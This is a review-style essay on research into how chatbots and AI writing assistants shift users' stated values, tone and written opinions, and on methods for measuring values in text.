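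Most of the effect came from self-enhancement, whose centred score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Self-enhancement has a weight of three sevenths, so this rise contributes about 0.24 to the axis, which is more than half of the effect for ChatGPT and about three quarters for Gemini. Centred self-transcendence fell, but much of this apparent loss of concern for others came from the centring, as in the invented example. The raw score fell by only 0.01 to 0.20, while people's average rating of all the portraits rose by 0.07 to 0.26.

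By the third round, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none of the differences was significant. All the groups, including the control group, which had no conversation, were 0.2 to 0.3 points further towards personal focus than in the first round. Repeating the task evidently moves people in this direction. Without a control group, the researchers might have concluded that half of the chatbots' influence lasted. The intervals are wide enough that a lasting effect of up to about 0.3 points remains possible.

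It is also unclear what ended the shift. In the third round, which took about six minutes, people read and wrote about a new dilemma. The effect may have faded by itself, or the new dilemma may have displaced it. A group that waited six minutes and then answered the questionnaire without a new dilemma would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The three chatbots had similar effects even though their first replies ranged from a median of 87 words for Gemini to 191 for Claude. The largest gap in effect between two chatbots was 0.145 points, but with groups of 50 the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.37 or more, so it could have missed moderate differences.

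People who liked their chatbot more did not shift noticeably further. Participants rated it on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, the ratings explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in the shifts, which was not statistically significant. The control group liked its fixed text almost as much as the others liked the chatbot. A user's opinion of a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether it has influenced their answers, as it was in the Hong Kong study.

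### Direction and strength

Rahman and colleagues also describe each group's change as a direction on Schwartz's circle. They place openness to change at 0°, self-transcendence at 90°, conservation at 180° and self-enhancement at 270°. Personal focus is then at 315°, halfway between self-enhancement and openness. They break down the changes in the four centred scores with the formula

change at angle θ = *a*₀ + *A* cos(θ − φ) + *q* cos 2θ

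where φ is the direction of the change, *A* is its size and *a*₀ is a constant shared by all four scores. The last term, *q*, captures whatever doesn't fit a single direction, such as openness and conservation rising together although they are opposites.

In the ChatGPT group, values shifted by an amplitude (*A*) of 0.412 in the direction φ = 300°. Self-enhancement is 30° from that direction, so it rose by 0.412 × cos 30° = 0.36, and self-transcendence, its opposite, fell by the same amount. Openness rose by 0.21 and conservation fell by 0.21. These figures leave out a shared constant that adds a little to all four. The direction was 298° for Claude and 290° for Gemini, so all three groups shifted in directions within 25° of personal focus. The control group shifted about a third as far, in the direction of 17°.

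Rahman and colleagues call this a rotation and compare it to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass needle. At least 99 per cent of the change in each chatbot group fitted a single direction. The average would be about two thirds for random changes of equal size in four scores, so the shift was more orderly than noise. This order doesn't show that the change was deep, because temporary shifts in momentary values also tend to follow the circle.

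People may have started to distinguish less between the portraits, perhaps from boredom, which could explain part of the shift towards the personal side but not all of it. The groups began on the social side, so more uniform ratings would have brought their social scores down towards the average and their personal scores up. But even completely uniform ratings would only bring the axis to zero, and the chatbot groups crossed to the personal side.

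The groups did differ later in how far apart people rated their most and least important values. Two people may both put self-transcendence first and self-enhancement last, but one rates them 6 and 1 while the other rates them 4.5 and 3.5. Rahman and colleagues calculated the distance between each person's profile and the average of everyone else in their group. Immediately after the conversations, these distances had not changed significantly relative to the control group. In the third round, they were 8 to 22 per cent smaller than at the start in the chatbot groups and 12 per cent larger in the control group.

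When the researchers analyzed magnitude and direction separately, they found narrowing only in magnitude (*p* = 0.004, compared with *p* = 0.60 for direction). People had become more alike in how sharply they ranked their values, but their rankings remained as varied as before. Immediately after the conversations, the rankings were, if anything, slightly more varied than in the control group.

The narrowing also appeared under several other measures of spread, and no single participant was responsible for it. But about half of it came from the control group spreading out, and reading a fixed text does not explain why that happened one task later. The result is best treated as a curiosity until another experiment finds the same pattern.

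### The values that models express by default

Rahman and colleagues think an explanation most plausibly starts with the values the models already express. Developers shape these on purpose. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from it. Many audits have also found that models answer surveys much as people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries do. People in those countries tend to give more weight to autonomy and achievement than people elsewhere, so a model with the same leaning might pull its users towards personal focus.

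But the participants were Americans, the population the models supposedly resemble. It isn't obvious why a chatbot with typical American values would shift Americans' values in any direction. The explanation works only if the models' values are more extreme than their users'.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten original values, using 150,000 queries per model. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Most were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other (0.484 on the paper's distance measure). Most of the larger commercial models were closest to a type of person who is high in stimulation, power and self-direction, which describes about one in ten respondents. These models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, the version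 that Rahman and colleagues used.

Results from Schwartz's own questionnaire are nearly the opposite. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the 40-item version to ten models from American and Chinese companies. The models rated self-direction, universalism and benevolence highly, and power, achievement and tradition low. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review covering mostly older models, also reports that they favour self-transcendence and conservation over power and achievement. Power and achievement make up most of self-enhancement, the group of values that rose among the people who talked with a chatbot. If those people had just adopted the values in the models' questionnaire answers, their self-enhancement scores should have fallen.

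The values a model reports on a questionnaire may differ from those in the replies it tends to write. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models on 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Ratings by 681 people had linked many of these replies to particular values. The researchers calculated each model's probability of producing each reply and used these probabilities to rank its values. This ranking correlated at only 0.31 with the model's ranking on the 40-item questionnaire, whereas two versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74. In all eight models, power ranked higher when measured by reply probabilities than on the questionnaire.

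This means chatbots could express more self-enhancement in conversation than in their questionnaire answers. The evidence for this is weak, because a value can move up from a low rank without reaching a high one, and because none of the eight models was among the three that participants talked with. The results for most other values also varied from model to model.

*Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, used Claude to label the values that earlier versions of Claude had expressed in 308,210 real conversations from February 2025, all involving some subjective judgment. The most common values were helpfulness and professionalism (each in 23 per cent of conversations), transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Practical and intellectual values made up more than half of all the labels. When Claude supported a value that a user had stated, it expressed the same value about a fifth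 of the time.

Little of this seems to promote wealth or status. However, Claude was especially likely to express "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice, which may matter for the dilemmas. For the young carer or the stepson, emphasising boundaries would favour their own plans over their families' claims on them. That would count as personal focus, but it would probably raise self-direction more than achievement or power. The labels also come from a model judging related models, and they do not correspond closely to Schwartz's groups.

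In July 2026, Anthropic published a newer study that reduced the thousands of value labels to a few dimensions by grouping values that tend to appear together. According to The Decoder, it covered 309,815 conversations from May 2026 and three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Languages differed most in the balance between warmth and rigour. Replies in Hindi and Arabic were warmer, while those in English leaned towards accuracy and analysis, according to Business Today's *Anthropic study puts Hindi among Claude's warmest languages* (2026). An analytical discussion of a job offer might give salary and seniority more room than affection, though a rigorous answer can also give proper weight to a partner's feelings. Nobody has tested whether this difference in style affects users' values.

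The audits' results thus vary with the method, so whichever way users had moved, some audit would have seemed to explain it. The similarity between the three chatbots is also inconclusive. In the study by Huang, Qin and colleagues, models chose almost identically when picking an action in 3,000 dilemmas from the Reddit collection that Rahman and colleagues also used, so a shared leaning could explain why the chatbots had similar effects. But the models' average pattern of choices also correlated at 0.99 with that of 47 Americans, which leaves little sign of a leaning that would pull Americans away from their usual judgments. For everyday requests, by contrast, *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that models often differed from one another, as well as from people, in the values behind their responses.

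The three chatbots also had the same instructions, opening question and dilemmas. If discussing these dilemmas with any attentive partner raises self-enhancement, all three would have had the same effect whatever values their developers had given them.

### Ideas brought to mind, and time to think

Even without promoting self-enhancement, a chatbot could raise it in a user just by bringing it to mind, as a song can do for pleasure. Someone who has spent ten minutes discussing a promotion may find the portrait of an ambitious person more familiar. Chatbots may be particularly likely to have this effect because they tend to spell values out. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that models and people wrote for stories. The models' morals expressed Schwartz's values more often, whichever model did the labelling.

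The shift was gone one task later and had no link with how much people liked the chatbot, and both findings fit this explanation. The direction of the shift is harder to explain, because each dilemma involves obligations to other people as well as personal interests, and a balanced discussion should bring both to mind. Participants may already have been thinking about the obligations after reading about a worried partner or a sibling who needs care, so the chatbot mostly added practical points about money and careers. Another possibility is that many people already rate concern for others near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for it to rise.

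The transcripts could help decide between these possibilities, but Rahman and colleagues don't report how often the chatbots brought up pay, status or family. People's advice echoed their own conversations, so the content evidently affected them, but the people whose advice echoed the chatbot most did not shift furthest. If bringing ideas to mind is the cause, the effect should be larger after the job offer, with its higher salary and senior title, than after the carer's dilemma. The researchers argue that the pattern was not tied to one dilemma because the analysis adjusted for which one people had read. That adjustment removes differences in average scores between the dilemmas, but it doesn't show that the conversations had an effect in all three. Testing each dilemma separately would give only weak evidence, with about 17 people per chatbot for each.

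A simpler explanation is that people who talked with a chatbot spent longer on the dilemma. The second round took them 12.4 to 13.7 minutes, compared with 9.1 minutes in the control group, a median difference of 3.7 minutes. They also had to write at least five messages, while the control group only had to scroll through a text. In the older experiments without AI, asking people to list reasons for and against a value was enough to change their ratings. Perhaps anyone who spends several more minutes writing about a conflict between ambition and family would rate ambition higher, even without a chatbot.

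Within the chatbot groups, people who received more words from the chatbot did not shift further. This is weak evidence against the idea that reading more of the chatbot's text influences people more, but it does not measure the effect of thinking. Most people also stopped at or near the five-message minimum, so the experiment is of little use for comparing short conversations with long ones.

Rahman and colleagues also deliberately limited the fixed text to facts and considerations already in the dilemma, while a live chatbot could raise anything, such as the chance of negotiating a later start date or how a senior title would affect the person's next job. The comparison therefore combines the effect of conversing with the effect of hearing new considerations, and it slightly overstates how much conversation itself adds to reading.

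The design excludes several other explanations. Both groups wrote advice, saw the "AI assistant" label, and answered the same forms in the same order, so neither the label nor familiarity with the questionnaire can explain the difference between them. Random assignment controls for regression to the mean, and the groups started with similar scores. A quirk of one product is also unlikely to be the cause, because the study used three models from three companies.

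The shift towards personal focus may have come from the models' default values, ideas the conversation brought to mind, new considerations, the extra time, or some combination of these. To separate them, an experimenter could have one group answer five fixed questions about the dilemma in writing, for as long as the others talk with a chatbot. Another group could talk with a chatbot that may discuss only what the dilemma already contains. If the people writing alone shifted just as far, the chatbot's values would be irrelevant, and it would have contributed by keeping people thinking for a few more minutes.

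## What people write after talking with a chatbot

Participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues wrote their advice before answering each questionnaire, so the researchers could also look for the chatbots' influence in the advice itself. A chatbot can influence the manner, content or position of what people write. A message to a friend about the job offer may be warmer or longer than usual for that person (manner), mention a later start date that the chatbot brought up (content), or recommend the move when the person would otherwise have advised against it (position). These changes can occur separately, since a message can include many of the chatbot's ideas and still argue against them.

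How someone produced the text also matters. Messages to a chatbot are replies to what it has just written. When an assistant offers to finish people's sentences, the text is partly the assistant's. What people write alone afterwards is better evidence that something from the conversation has stayed with them.

### Tone and style

People often drift towards the wording of whoever they are talking with, and Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same with computers. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) looked for this linguistic accommodation in a task with a clear goal. A chatbot called NAVI, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, guided people across a map from a train station to their embassy. Of 470 people in the United States, 155 talked with a friendly version that encouraged them and sometimes commented on landmarks, 157 talked with a direct version that gave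 only brief directions, and 158 followed written instructions without a chatbot.

The friendly version of NAVI wrote longer messages and used more positive words than the direct version, but the people who talked with it did neither. A measure of writing style also gave no sign that people wrote more like the version they had talked with. Friendliness made people more satisfied with the conversation (*d* = 0.36), so they evidently noticed it. Of those who used the friendly version, 76 per cent found the embassy, compared with 62 per cent of those who used the direct version.

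Derner and colleagues then counted words in 37 categories, such as pronouns and numbers, and tested whether people who received more words in a category also wrote more of them. The correlation was significant in 15 categories after correction for multiple tests. It was highest for work-related words (0.43) and numbers (0.39), and negative for conjunctions (−0.23).

These correlations don't show whether people were following NAVI or NAVI was following them. NAVI responded to people's messages, so someone who asked how many streets to cross would get a number back. People were randomly assigned to a friendly or a direct version of NAVI, and that comparison showed no accommodation. The researchers suggest that the short, tightly constrained task may be the reason, since asking for directions leaves little room for style.

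Tone changed more in open-ended conversations. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with two versions of a chatbot, in random order, as if getting to know someone. GPT-4 then labelled each message as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The table shows how much more negative the messages were with the first-named version.

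| Versions compared | People | Chatbot's negative messages (*d*) | People's negative messages (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious and calm | 89 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Introverted and extroverted | 97 | 0.36 | no significant difference |
| Opposite of the user's personality and same as the user's | 100 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

People wrote more negatively when the chatbot did, but only in the two experiments where the chatbot versions clearly differed in negativity. The extroverted chatbot's messages were far more positive than the introverted one's (*d* = 1.61), but the people who talked with it did not write more positively.

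Castiello and colleagues interpret the mirrored tone as a sign that people feel closer to a chatbot that resembles them. The increase in negative messages to the anxious chatbot was larger among participants who were more anxious themselves, which supports this interpretation. But in the third experiment, the version that shared the user's personality was also less negative, so people responding only to its tone would have produced the same result.

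People may also reply negatively without imitating the chatbot. If a chatbot writes that it can't stop worrying, "that sounds awful" is an ordinary response, and a program that labels tone would probably count it as negative. People also felt less connected to the anxious version than to the calm one (*d* = 0.62), so some of the negative messages may have expressed irritation. The researchers analysed only messages from the conversations, so the study doesn't show whether the tone carried over into anything people wrote later.

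### Words and ideas from the conversation

Rahman and colleagues did examine text that people wrote after the conversation. Participants typed their advice into a plain editor that blocked pasting, so any words from the chatbot had to pass through their own heads and hands. To measure how much they had taken over, the researchers removed common words such as "the" and "for" and calculated

overlap = (different words in the advice that the chatbot also used) / (all different words in the advice)

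Suppose a chatbot writes, "A later start date might help your partner," and the person then writes, "Ask the company for a later start date." Leaving out "the," "for" and "a," the person's sentence has five words. Three of them ("later," "start" and "date") also appear in the chatbot's sentence, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.60.

That number alone proves little, because any two texts about the same job offer will share some words. The researchers therefore also compared each person's advice with a stranger's conversation about the same dilemma with the same model. Suppose the stranger's chatbot wrote, "The company is offering more money." Only "company" matches, so the overlap is 1/5 = 0.20. Subtracting this from 0.60 leaves 0.40, the part that shared subject matter doesn't explain.

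The same calculation works for pairs of neighbouring words. Without the common words, the advice contains four pairs: "ask company", "company later", "later start" and "start date". The person's own chatbot used two of them and the stranger's used none, so the difference is 0.50.

The real differences were much smaller. The last column of the table compares meaning instead of words. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

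| Chatbot | Extra overlap in single words | Extra overlap in two-word phrases | Extra similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Claude | 0.068 | not significant | 0.030 |
| Gemini | 0.052 | not significant | 0.023 |

An extra overlap of 0.065 amounts to two or three words in a piece of advice with 40 different content words. People copied almost nothing word for word, since the longest sequence their advice shared with the chatbot's messages averaged only about one and a half content words. But the effect was fairly consistent across people, at about half a standard deviation for single words.

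The comparison with a stranger's conversation could miss some of the chatbots' influence. If ChatGPT tells everyone to think about the rent, and everyone then writes about the rent, each person's advice will overlap as much with a stranger's conversation as with their own, and the difference will be zero. This could have happened because each model wrote very similar replies to different people. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the replies one person received had an average similarity of about 0.89 to those another person received, while people's own messages scored 0.49 to 0.56.

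The comparison could also count a person's own ideas as the chatbot's. Someone who already thinks the start date is negotiable may say so in the conversation, and the chatbot may repeat it. If the person then includes the idea in their advice, the overlap rises even though the idea didn't come from the chatbot. The researchers compared the advice with all of the chatbot's messages together, including those that responded to the person's ideas.

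The chatbot's first reply would provide a cleaner test, because everyone sent the same opening message and differences in what people typed could not have affected it. If a person's advice resembled the first reply they received more than the first reply someone else received, the chatbot must have influenced the person. This effect might be hard to detect, however, if the first replies differed as little as the replies in general.

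People who had talked with ChatGPT also wrote more focused advice. The researchers measured focus by the average distance in meaning between pairs of sentences. Relative to the control group, this distance fell by 0.064 with ChatGPT, 0.043 with Gemini and 0.029 with Claude, but only the ChatGPT result remained significant after correction. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.055 or more, so the other two chatbots may have had a similar but weaker effect. The advice had not become shorter, more repetitive or poorer in vocabulary. The difference in focus had disappeared by the next dilemma.

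People who used the same chatbot also did not write more alike. The researchers measured how far each text was from the average of the others on the same dilemma in the same group, and found no significant change relative to the control group. On a two-dimensional map of everyone's advice, the dilemma explained 81 per cent of the variation, and the chatbot or fixed text explained 0.6 per cent. Each group had so few people per dilemma that the study could have missed a slight convergence, though probably not a strong one.

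### Writing with a biased assistant

Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people recommended, so their text analysis can't show whether anyone changed their position. Most of the evidence on that comes from writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence, like the automatic completions in email programs.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

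Independent judges then rated every sentence. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Each assistant shifted the opinion expressed in the text by about half a standard deviation. Haste explains some of the shift, which was larger among people who finished quickly. But the shift was still *d* = 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes, and people wrote 63 per cent of the sentences entirely themselves.

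People's attitudes shifted in the same direction as their posts, but by less. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction (*d* = 0.19). Judging people's opinions from their posts would therefore have overestimated the change by a factor of more than two.

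A later study, *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), examined how an assistant's ideas enter a text. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, and showed each a replay of their own session. Many described judging the suggestions instead of working out their own views. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Most felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, though they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

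The interviews also show that an assistant can influence what people write about without persuading them of its position. Two people who disagreed with their assistant wrote rebuttals of its points, so the assistant had led them to state the opposite view more fully.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions. If people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times as high. When the researchers counted only text people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. This fits the accounts in the interviews, but part of the association could run the other way. The assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction.

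Comparing whole groups reduces this problem. People who wrote with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without AI, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about staying connected. The assistants therefore changed which topics people wrote about as well as the position they took.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 experiment, extended its method to more divisive questions in a study published in March 2026. The study had more than 2,500 participants, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the issues included standardized tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons.

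The new study also improved on the old one by measuring attitudes in advance. Jakesch and colleagues compared the groups' answers only after the task, because asking people for an overall judgment beforehand might have committed them to a view. In the second new experiment, the researchers had asked 1,097 people for their attitudes weeks earlier, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The attitudes of people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not shift.

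According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the study, most people were unaware of the influence, and warning them about it did not reduce the effect. Similarly, in the experiment with partisan chatbots, recognizing the bias made little difference. This may be because people who are warned know to be on guard but still lack the arguments that the assistant leaves out.

### Suggestions that fit one culture better than another

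An assistant can change people's writing even if nobody has told it to take a side. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose the first three to bring out visible customs and the email to bring out underlying values, such as how a person relates to authority. About half the participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

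With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They named Western foods more often and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. The change in writing can happen without persuasion. In an illustration in the paper, a writer who was going to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan sees "Sylvester Stallone" on the screen and settles for him.

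These texts are not good evidence that the writers had become more Western in their values or even their tastes. Accepting a suggestion is easier than typing, and participants paid to write at least 50 words about food had little reason to insist on the right dish. Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with and without suggestions, but did not have people write alone after using the assistant. The groups were also small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI.

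The results still matter for readers, who see only the finished text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates the risk of distortion, which it treats as a change in how readers perceive writers and their views.

Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which stories written with ideas from AI also resembled one another more than stories written without them. Their own participants' advice did not converge, and the difference in how people wrote may explain why. An assistant can put the same phrase into the text of everyone who accepts it, whereas a person who writes alone after a conversation has to remember an idea and find words for it. But the studies differ in other ways too. The advice came from Americans discussing a specific dilemma, which already determined most of what they wrote about.

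### From writing to belief

The simplest explanation for the shift in attitudes after writing with a biased assistant is that people read its arguments and found some convincing. Two older psychological theories suggest that the act of writing also contributes.

According to self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly from what they do, much as they would work out someone else's. A person with no firm view of social media who has just written four sentences in its favour may conclude that they quite like it. Jakesch and colleagues consider this a plausible part of the explanation, because the assistant changes what people do before they have formed an opinion.

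When people adapt a message to suit their audience, their own memory of the subject can shift to match what they said, an effect called "saying is believing." Someone who describes a colleague to a manager who likes him may dwell on his strengths, and may later remember him as more capable than they otherwise would have. In the job offer example, a person who writes an encouraging message to an ambitious friend might afterwards recall the higher salary better than the partner's objections.

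Self-perception and saying-is-believing predict different patterns. If self-perception explains the effect, it should be largest among people who had no settled opinion, and it should shrink when people don't regard the text as their own, for instance because a researcher told them which side to argue. If saying-is-believing explains it, the effect should depend on the audience, and people should remember the facts in a way that fits their message. A researcher could test this by having people write about the same dilemma for either an ambitious friend or a homesick one, then asking them a day later to recall the details of the dilemma.

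No experiment described here has run these tests, but in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, the interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. If reading the arguments were all that mattered, the two should have had about the same effect. But the difference may also arise because people read a suggestion more carefully when it appears in the middle of a sentence they are trying to finish. In the sessions Bhat and colleagues analysed, suggestions were on the screen for nearly two of the roughly four minutes people spent writing.

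Scientific American also reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. This seems to count against self-perception, since these people had accepted no text from which to infer a new opinion, but suggestions also influence what people type themselves. Someone who rejected every suggestion might still have written a post that leaned towards the assistant's side, and then inferred a new opinion from it. To rule this out, researchers would have to check which side those people took in their own sentences.

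Writing may likewise have contributed to the shift towards personal focus in the study by Rahman and colleagues, who mention both theories. A person who had just typed an argument for taking the job might have rated ambition higher on the questionnaire. The study found no link between how much people borrowed from the chatbot and how far they shifted, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the overlap measures borrowed words and not what the person advised. Someone could describe the start date, salary and senior title in the chatbot's words and still tell their friend to stay.

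A better test would have half of the participants rate the portraits straight after the conversation and the other half write their advice before rating them. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would show the effect of writing the advice.

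## When stated and expressed values disagree

After discussing the job offer with a chatbot, someone might write advice full of the chatbot's ideas but rate every portrait on the questionnaire the same as before. Someone else might rate achievement higher but give the same advice as before. These mismatches could show how a chatbot influences people, but stated and expressed values also disagree in people who have never used one. Researchers need to know how large that disagreement usually is before they can interpret a mismatch after a conversation.

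### Word lists and themes

The oldest automatic method for measuring values in text is counting words. For *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues compiled more than 1,000 terms, each linked to one of Schwartz's ten original values. They refined and tested the list on 526 million words of Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters by about 182,000 people. For seven of the ten values, the text scores had correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 with the writers' questionnaire answers.

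Earlier attempts did no better. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a study of 799 Reddit users that applied a general-purpose word list to each person's latest 1,000 contributions. No word category had a correlation above 0.18 with any value. Together, the categories accounted for 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores, and with so many categories, some of that fit is bound to be due to chance.

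Counting words from a list also doesn't show how a writer uses them. "Money" is counted the same way in "take the money" and "money isn't everything."

Topic methods start from the texts instead of from a theory. For *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write for six minutes about the values that guide their lives and for six more about everything they had done in the past week. A program dropped very common and very rare words, then grouped words that tended to appear in the same essays into themes. One theme included "God", "Bible" and "church". A person's score on a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it, so four empathy words in a 100-word essay give a score of 4 per cent.

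The program found 16 themes in the essays about values. When a theme was related to participants' scores on Schwartz's survey, the correlation was typically about 0.1 to 0.2. People who wrote a lot about faith tended to score high on tradition, but the theme of hard work and goals had no correlation as large as 0.1 with any of the ten values, including achievement.

One participant's essay shows how this can happen. The participant writes about trying to keep a moral standing with everyone, work hard, earn money honestly and stay positive. On the survey, the same person rated achievement and benevolence close to their own average (0.03 and 0.08 points above it) and power far lower (1.72 points below it). Both the essay and the ratings could be accurate, because the essay describes a decent, hard-working life, while the survey measures how much each of a fixed set of goals matters compared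 with the others.

Boyd and colleagues argue that text is the better measure, because the themes in people's values essays predicted what they wrote about their week better than the survey did. But this comparison favours text, because each person wrote both essays in the same session, and someone who likes to write about church will probably do so in both.

### Language models as readers

Language models can take account of the whole sentence. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes models that detect whether a Reddit post refers to a value and whether the writer is for or against it. The models detected strong opposition to conformity in a forum for vegans, while a word list might have shown only that people mentioned conformity often.

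The newest raters work from instructions alone, without special training. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gives a model definitions of all nineteen values and has it rate from 1 to 6 how strongly a text reflects each one. The model must ignore any mention of a value's name and rate only the recommendation, actions, trade-offs and reasoning. A text containing "this supports benevolence" therefore doesn't rate higher on benevolence unless it also recommends helping someone. This matters after a conversation with a chatbot, because a person may have picked up the chatbot's vocabulary without adopting its priorities.

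*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) relies less on the model's interpretation. People answer questions about concrete situations, then choose and rank labels for the values behind each answer. GPT-5.4 only sorts these labels into Schwartz's ten values, and the top-ranked label counts double. Because people report their own values, the scores are closer to stated values than expressed ones.

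Human readers often disagree about which value a text expresses, which limits how well any classifier can do. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve people read short Russian texts and chose the most prominent of the ten values in each. Two readers labelled each of the 1,000 texts, and they agreed on 62.4 per cent of them. With ten labels, they would agree on about 10 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that removes chance, is therefore about

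(0.624 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.58

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements probably involved neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, which are hard to tell apart by design. The texts were also easier than most, since two language models had already agreed on a main value for each. Real advice about a job offer usually touches on several values at once.

### A month of chat

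Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a model could work out people's values from small talk. Twenty people in their twenties exchanged messages for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and played a curious friend. Day's instructions did not mention values. Each person sent it 159 messages on average, on topics such as rodeos, video games and burnout. A model then used only the chats to answer all 57 items of the PVQ-RR on each person's behalf. The researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

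The two sets of answers agreed moderately. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. One reason may be that tradition seldom comes up in casual chat, since only 6 per cent of the conversation topics concerned culture. One participant similarly said that work had dominated their chats but was only one part of their life. Day also had instructions to bring up new topics, so what people revealed depended partly on the chatbot.

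Participants then saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers. If participants had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. People may have recognized their earlier answers in the chart, so the result doesn't prove that the questionnaire was more accurate.

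Even so, 13 of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Their other ratings suggest that an account of someone's values can sound fairly convincing without containing anything specific to that person. They rated, from 1 to 6, how much AI-written answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0, but even answers written without any information about them averaged between 3.4 and 3.7.

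### How much of the gap is noise

Two noisy measures of the same thing correlate at less than 1. If the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, the correlation that researchers observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of text score)

where a reliability of 1 means no noise. In the trial that Rahman and colleagues ran to check their short questionnaire forms, the reliability of a single form was between 0.66 and 0.84 for the four groups of values, with an average of 0.76. No comparable figure exists for text scores in general, but the agreement between human readers, 0.58, can serve as a rough stand-in. If stated and expressed values were identical, the two measures would then correlate at about

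√(0.76 × 0.58) = 0.66

Ponizovskiy and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. On these assumptions, noise accounts for about two fifths to just over half of the shortfall from perfect agreement. Correcting for it would raise the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.60, which still leaves a substantial gap.

The stand-in probably exaggerates the noise in scores based on years of someone's posts, because errors in single texts largely cancel out, so more of the gap would be real. For one short piece of advice, noise is likely to be worse. Either way, the two methods seem to measure partly different things. People write about what is happening to them and what their readers want to hear, and they may never mention a value they take for granted.

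### Values and behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's stated values with their own reports of how often they did things that express each of the ten values. In further studies, partners and peers reported the behaviour instead. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

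Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms may explain the difference. Most people help a friend move house, whether or not they rate benevolence especially highly, so helping reveals little about their priorities. Few people feel obliged to go skydiving, so people who skydive probably like excitement.

Boyd and colleagues point out that in much of this research people report both their values and their behaviour, so the correlation may only show that they describe themselves consistently. The behaviours are also often vague, such as "change plans spontaneously" as a sign of stimulation. Records of behaviour avoid the problem of self-report, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues regard writing as one such record, since a text is something its author did. On that view, their correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 estimate how closely values and behaviour are related.

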